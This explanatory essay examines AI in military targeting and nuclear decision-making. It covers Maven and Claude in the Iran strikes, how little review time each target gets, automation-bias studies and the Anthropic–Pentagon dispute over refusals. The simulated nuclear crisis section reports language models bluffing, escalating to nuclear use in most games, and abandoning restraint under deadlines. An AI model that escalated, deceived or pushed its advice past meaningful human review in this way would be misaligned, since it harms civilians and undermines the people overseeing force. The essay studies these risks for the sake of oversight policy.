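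People made similar mistakes before AI. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its maps and databases did not show the embassy's new location. AI increases the number of records that planners can turn into strikes before anyone checks them. If one record in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian building as a military one, a campaign against 500 targets will probably avoid every such building, but a campaign against 13,000 will hit about 13 of them unless somebody finds the errors first.

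It is still unclear whether Maven or Claude suggested the school, raised its priority or only displayed an entry that people had chosen from an old list. The Pentagon also has not said how long anyone spent checking the site, or whether slower planning would have led someone to the analyst's note. More than 120 House Democrats asked on 12 March whether AI had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times.

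Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the defence secretary's advisers wanted to delay releasing the findings until after the elections, although a Pentagon official said the inquiry was still under way. The Pentagon had not published the findings when O'Connor wrote in late November. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission has found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the mission's report and accused Iran of war crimes.

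Mistakes of this kind could also start a much larger war. In September, CNN reported that AI-generated intelligence had led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military discovered the error only after moving forces to make the ship submit to an inspection. Wattan News Agency reported that, according to one source, the incident had nearly caused a war.

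### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Supporters of AI targeting hope it will spare civilians by identifying targets more accurately. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for this benefit in Somalia and did not find it. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties from air strikes, published his investigation with The Intercept on 18 November. The investigation draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which reveals that the American military took Maven to an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Engineers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

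Shabibi found that civilian harm increased when the Maven software arrived. The number of American strikes that used Maven is classified, so the finding relies on timing and cannot show which deaths the software contributed to.

American tactics in Somalia were changing in the same years. Trump relaxed the rules for strikes there in March 2017, and the number of strikes rose sharply. Common Dreams cites a count of 63 in 2019, compared with 48 during the eight years of Barack Obama's presidency. More strikes can kill more civilians even if each strike kills fewer on average. Suppose a force raises its strikes from 10 to 40 a year while average civilian deaths per strike fall from two to one. Total deaths would still double, from 20 to 40 a year. If deaths per strike had risen instead, the looser rules could explain the increase just as well as the software could.

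The investigation therefore weakens confident claims that Maven protected civilians much more than it supports the claim that Maven killed them. The military could test both claims by releasing its records of which strikes used the software.

Official casualty figures are of little help. The Intercept (2020) reported that, as of February that year, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Airwars later estimated that American forces had killed between 92 and 167 civilians there since 2007.

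A 2019 attack in Syria provides more direct evidence about Maven's role. While American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack on it. Two farm workers died, and a third, named Barakat, lost his right arm. The detection was correct, but it did not establish who was inside the vehicle. The American military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

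### What follows for a lead in AI

The Iran war is strong evidence against the theory that a state wins by finding and destroying targets faster than its enemy can respond. The United States could do this for more than five weeks against an opponent with no nuclear weapons and no comparable AI, but it could not subdue Iran and so fell short even of subnuclear dominance.

AI's effect on the outcome is harder to judge. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, sees the war as one more failure of strategic air power, the attempt to defeat a country mainly by bombing it. On this view, the United States would probably have failed without Maven too, only more slowly. Bombing has sometimes worked when the demand was limited. In 1999, Serbia withdrew its forces from Kosovo after 78 days of NATO air strikes, although it also faced diplomatic pressure and a possible ground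 invasion. Iran's leaders had more reason to hold out because Trump's aims included removing them from power.

The choice of aims also weakens the comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's main precedent. The coalition in that war had a large army on the ground and wanted to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, which an army can do. Air strikes alone could not install a friendly government in Tehran. Killing senior figures may even have made a settlement less likely, since a security source quoted by The Times thought it had strengthened Iran's hardliners.

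Iran also had foreign help. The Lowy Institute describes Chinese companies supplying it with satellite images of American forces and an ingredient for missile fuel, while Russia reportedly provided targeting intelligence, spare parts and drones. A country with little advanced AI of its own could therefore use some of what stronger countries had. The United States would find it harder to isolate China, which makes many of these things itself. Rising fuel prices and falling public support in the United States limited how long its leaders could continue the war. A government less answerable to voters might have kept bombing, but it would still have needed targets.

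None of this settles what superintelligence could do. Maven helped people choose targets for existing weapons, whereas Aschenbrenner expects AI to design and build new ones. Such AI might have found the launchers that survived, cleared mines as fast as Iran laid them or stopped nearly every drone. If so, the United States could have reopened the strait without Iran's consent, and Iran would have gained much less by holding out. Progress on those tasks would support the case for a decisive advantage better than a higher number of targets per day would.

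A weaker state may also be able to threaten the hardware AI depends on. In late November, Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top national security official, said that Iran would attack the data centres American companies are building in the Middle East if Trump resumed the wider war. Iran's missiles cannot reach data centres in the United States, so the threat affects where American companies can safely build more than whether they can stay ahead in AI.

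## Whether people keep real control over the use of force

Admiral Cooper's assurance that people made the final decisions in Iran could be true even if those people had little chance to decide otherwise. An officer who approves a list of targets without time to check it has formally authorised the attacks, but the contents of a database and the software's ranking of the targets have largely determined what the missiles hit.

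### What real control requires

Diplomats and campaigners often use the phrase "meaningful human control", but they don't agree on what makes control meaningful. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an essay from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, describes two cases where it is doubtful that control is meaningful. In one, a person supervises a fleet of drones but can't intervene in real time. In the other, an operator approves a target but can't follow the reasoning of the neural network that chose it.

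A person who really controls a decision to use force needs at least four things:

- Enough time to examine the recommendation and think of alternatives.
- Some information that doesn't come from the system making the recommendation.
- The ability to refuse, without expecting punishment for being slow or difficult.
- Responsibility afterwards, which means that someone investigates mistakes and the people who made them have to answer for them.

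The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had the first three in September 1983, when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He had only a few minutes, but he knew that a real first strike would probably involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He correctly reported a false alarm. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly, which gave other officers little encouragement to doubt a machine.

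If the ground radar had taken its data from the same satellites, it would have repeated their error. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* warns that oversight may be an illusion when people rely on the same inputs as the machine. It adds that a system can steer people by controlling which options they see, even if they choose freely among them.

People can keep control without doing everything by hand. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET, points out that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick of an F/A-18 during a catapult launch because the flight computer is more reliable than they are. She thinks that just putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can cause accidents by overloading the operator. Her example works because the Navy has launched these aircraft many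 thousands of times and everyone agrees on what a good launch is, but choosing targets in a new war has no such track record or agreement.

Kahn expects armed forces to assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems much as they do when a ship runs aground. This depends on whether they are willing to investigate accidents and publish their findings, and the Pentagon's delay over the Minab school puts that willingness in doubt.

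### How many seconds remain for each target

Suppose a headquarters has ten trained reviewers who each work ten hours a day, giving them a total of 100 hours a day to check the targets that software recommends. A full check takes 30 minutes, including a look at recent images and a search for civilians nearby.

| Recommendations per day | Average time for each | Share that could receive a full check |
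|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 hours | 100% |
| 200 | 30 minutes | 100% |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | 20% |
| 5,000 | 72 seconds | 4% |
| 20,000 | 18 seconds | 1% |

A person approves every target in all five cases, so a rule that required only human approval would treat them alike. The headquarters would need 250 reviewers to check 5,000 recommendations properly, or 500 if two people examined each target independently.

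A sensible review team could approve an isolated missile launcher in the desert quickly and spend an hour on a building in a town. But a person or a system first has to sort the easy cases from the hard ones, and the sorting can repeat the mistake that the review is meant to catch. The American database listed the Minab school as a military site, so a system that sent reviewers only doubtful cases might never have sent them the school.

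The commander could also refuse to approve more than 200 targets a day. The software would then improve her choice of targets without increasing the number of attacks. This would preserve control but sacrifice much of the speed the military bought the software for.

### How control shrinks without anyone giving it up

A headquarters can move down the table without deciding to give up control. When recommendations rise from 200 to 300 a day, each reviewer has 20 minutes per target instead of 30, which may seem acceptable. If no visible disaster follows, the next increase seems acceptable too. Most recommendations may be sound, so reviewers get little warning when their checks stop catching the bad ones.

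Staff cuts also make software hard to switch off. If software lets ten analysts do work that once took 100, a government looking for savings will be tempted to keep only ten. It could dismiss the other 90 within months, but if it then added a net five trained analysts a year, replacing them would take 18 years. During that time, the commander could legally switch the software off but would have too few people to do the work without it.

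Dependence on one supplier can also make refusal difficult. On 27 November 2026, Poland signed a five-year agreement for Palantir's Maven Smart System, worth about $300 million. Its defence minister says that Poland will keep the servers and data and hold "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about Palantir, replies that keeping the servers doesn't settle who writes and updates the software, or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave in the third year. The minister says no European company offers anything comparable, and NATO already uses Maven. Poland may well be safer with the system, but rejecting its methods will be harder once Polish officers have learned to plan only with Maven.

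Fear of the enemy is a reason to take each of these steps. In 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, predicted that armies with AI agents in command would win "before technologically inferior forces even grasp that the game is under way". His company had a Pentagon contract for AI planning software, so he also had a commercial reason to say this. A commander who believes him will worry that a two-minute check could lose the war.

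The enemy may be delegating less than the commander thinks. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the defence analyst Singer (2026) describes Chinese leaders as wanting to direct military operations from Beijing, using machines that follow their orders. But if the United States shortened its checks because it wrongly expected China to do so, Chinese officers would then have a reason to shorten theirs.

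### Experiments on how people use machine advice

People made fatal mistakes with automated weapons long before language models. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries killed three friendly airmen. The system's automated tracking and identification had failed, and crews habitually relied on its automatic settings.

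Horowitz and Kahn studied such reliance by surveying about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in China and Russia, where they represented only city dwellers.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In each of the ten test rounds, they had either ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They also randomized whether the advice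 was right.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This figure may understate how readily they deferred, because random advice on a question with two possible answers contradicts a person only half the time. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser had supported, they must have given way in nearly half of the disagreements. The advice was right only half the time, so following it was no better than guessing, though the participants had no way of knowing that.

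People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

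Some of this is deference to advice in general. People switched most often for the human analyst when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in training. The measured effects were also small. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, and the main statistical models explained only about 2 percent of the variation in who switched.

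Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft, because they see no reason to expect the two groups to differ on this task. That is doubtful for a trained crew, which may have spent months learning where its system fails, or getting used to approving whatever it displays. The participants also had nothing at stake. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people defer to advice they can't assess, but it doesn't show how often an experienced officer would approve a bad target.

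Armed forces could measure how well reviewers catch the software's errors by planting some during exercises. Suppose a headquarters hides 100 false targets among 5,000 recommendations and its reviewers reject only 30 of the 100. Their approval would be a poor safeguard, however conscientious they felt. This would be a better test than counting rejections in a real campaign, because even careful reviewers should reject very little if the software is nearly always right.

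### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A commander who defers to an AI adviser depends on how that adviser behaves in a crisis. The most detailed recent evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

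On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal didn't have to match the action, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time and could choose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one, and the opponent couldn't tell it was accidental.

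At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. This is a share of games, not of decisions, although Singer describes it as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". In 76 percent of games, a model at least threatened a strategic nuclear attack, one on the enemy's homeland. Three games reached all-out nuclear war.

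| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic attack or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

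GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident made an already extreme choice worse. Gemini chose it deliberately once. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks.

The effect of deadlines is the most worrying result for anyone who would use such a model as an adviser. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. In one game, it showed restraint for most of 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the 19th, which an accident turned into all-out war. A general who tested the model in exercises without time pressure could conclude that it was too cautious, then get very different advice in an emergency. Payne acknowledges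 that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from other differences between the scenarios.

The rules of the game probably account for much of the escalation, and a model that escalated may simply have been playing well. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action tended to gain territory, and a side that gained enough won. The rules counted the result as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, but a real country that launched first would still face retaliation from surviving submarines. The instructions also gave one leader a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again.

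The games therefore don't predict how often a model would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons. Playing a leader who wants to win differs from advising one who wants to survive, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates, as Payne acknowledges. Developers have since released newer models. In a better test, current models would advise human officials in the same crisis, with and without a deadline, and researchers would measure how much the advice changed the officials' choices. The games do show that a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence of restraint in another.

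Earlier simulations with simpler methods raised similar concerns. Payne cites a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

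### Whether leaders would hand over nuclear decisions

Singer thinks research of this kind addresses the wrong danger, because no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. An enemy might deceive the system with false data, and there are no past nuclear wars between armed opponents to train it on. His main argument is political. Presidents are confident in their own judgement, and a president who wouldn't let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice would hardly let one choose nuclear war. Dictators are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, may order the use of nuclear weapons.

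He adds that armed forces have little need for AI in this role. They use it to find small, moving targets in a long campaign, whereas nuclear plans mostly cover large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none seeking AI to make nuclear decisions.

This argument is strong for confident leaders of secure states but weaker for a government that fears a disarming strike, as the Soviet Union's Perimeter system and North Korea's threat of automatic retaliation suggest. Neither required advanced AI or a leader who thought a machine's judgement was better than his own.

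A leader can also keep the launch decision but lose control of the judgments that inform it. He may never ask an AI system whether to fire, but his advisers may use one to judge whether a missile launch is a test, whether a ship is carrying nuclear parts or how the enemy will respond. AI-generated intelligence had already misled American commanders about a Chinese cargo ship in 2026. Singer shares much of this concern and warns that AI could make nuclear war more likely by intensifying the arms race, spreading false information and leaving people less time to think.

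He also doubts that people do well in such crises. Leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Some of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its first days, but President John F. Kennedy had time to reject them. Nuclear command systems traditionally gave leaders about 15 to 30 minutes to respond to an attack, but Singer says hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre around sensors could cut this to less than ten. If officials need five minutes to verify a warning and two to send an order, leaders would have 13 minutes to decide after a 20-minute warning but only one after an eight-minute warning.

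Keeping a person in charge is not enough to make a good decision likely. AI might help by spotting a false alarm or suggesting a peaceful option that frightened advisers had missed. Nobody has measured how the same leader would decide with and without AI advice in a real nuclear crisis, which would be the useful comparison.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Before 2026, Anthropic let the American military use Claude but prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the court's opinion, describes the conflict this caused. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put the phrase "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February, he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept such a term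 within three days, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The government used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that she held the Pentagon could reject Claude if it disliked the terms, but could not punish Anthropic with a wider campaign that also told contractors to stop unrelated business with it. A law firm's analysis, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), reports that she also found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

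On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case requires the supplier to have a bad motive, and the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had none. But the majority held that the 2018 Act requires only a reasonable finding of risk. They wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

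The judges accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if Claude refused to work during an operation. They cited a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, but the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

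On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may still use it.

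Both courts ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that refuses to let its AI select and attack targets by itself, not on whether AI should do so. There is a democratic case for the Pentagon's position, because voters elect the president and not Amodei. A company that could stop a lawful operation halfway through would also hold a dangerous power. But "any lawful use" leaves the limits to existing law and to Pentagon policies that officials can change without a vote in Congress. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance also mattered for people who may have few other ways to resist a government that no longer needs their work.

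The appeals court's reasoning could also weaken the safeguard of training AI to refuse certain orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want military AI to refuse to assist a coup, and Patell and Guest suggest training AI to refuse attacks that threaten another country's survival. If the Pentagon can exclude a supplier because its model might refuse an order, developers have a commercial reason to train their models not to refuse. The Pentagon could avoid this by writing the refusals it wants into its contracts.

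Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". The Pentagon therefore seems willing to accept some restrictions, but they offer little protection if the contracts leave their interpretation to the Pentagon.

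The bans on autonomous weapons also don't cover most of the ways people are losing control. A model that ranks 5,000 targets for an officer to approve isn't directing an autonomous weapon, even if she has only 72 seconds for each one. Claude was assisting American planners in Iran while Anthropic's terms still banned autonomous warfare.

### American policy and the UN talks

American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. Kahn defends the flexible wording because the right amount of human involvement varies by system, and stresses that people remain responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The same flexibility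 makes the rule hard to enforce. An officer who sets a drone's search area and target type hours before it attacks, and never sees what it hits, may still have exercised "appropriate" judgment.

The rule for nuclear weapons is clearer. Singer cites Section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorisation act, which calls for keeping a person in the loop for nuclear decisions, and the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi. Neither sets a minimum time for the decision or requires information from a source independent of the AI.

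Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2025 Project Ploughshares judged that the talks had helped develop ideas but had produced few concrete results. Some governments have tried to move part of the discussion to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. Some major military powers object because they consider the convention the proper place for it. The United States also led a voluntary declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but its future became uncertain when Trump returned to office.

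Negotiators have begun to consider more than whether a person is present. Kahn notes that both the American-led declaration and the draft text from the UN talks mention automation bias. A treaty could go further by requiring realistic training, tests with planted errors and a minimum time for reviewing certain targets. It would also have to cover decision-support systems, because a ban on weapons that attack without approval would still allow a headquarters to approve a target every 18 seconds.

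A rule requiring human control would be difficult to enforce because a drone looks the same whether or not its operator can overrule it, and a software update could remove that ability overnight. Records of how long each reviewer spent on a target, and what evidence they opened, would be more useful to inspectors than the drone. But an enemy could use these records to learn how the headquarters chooses targets, so armed forces would be reluctant to share them during a war.
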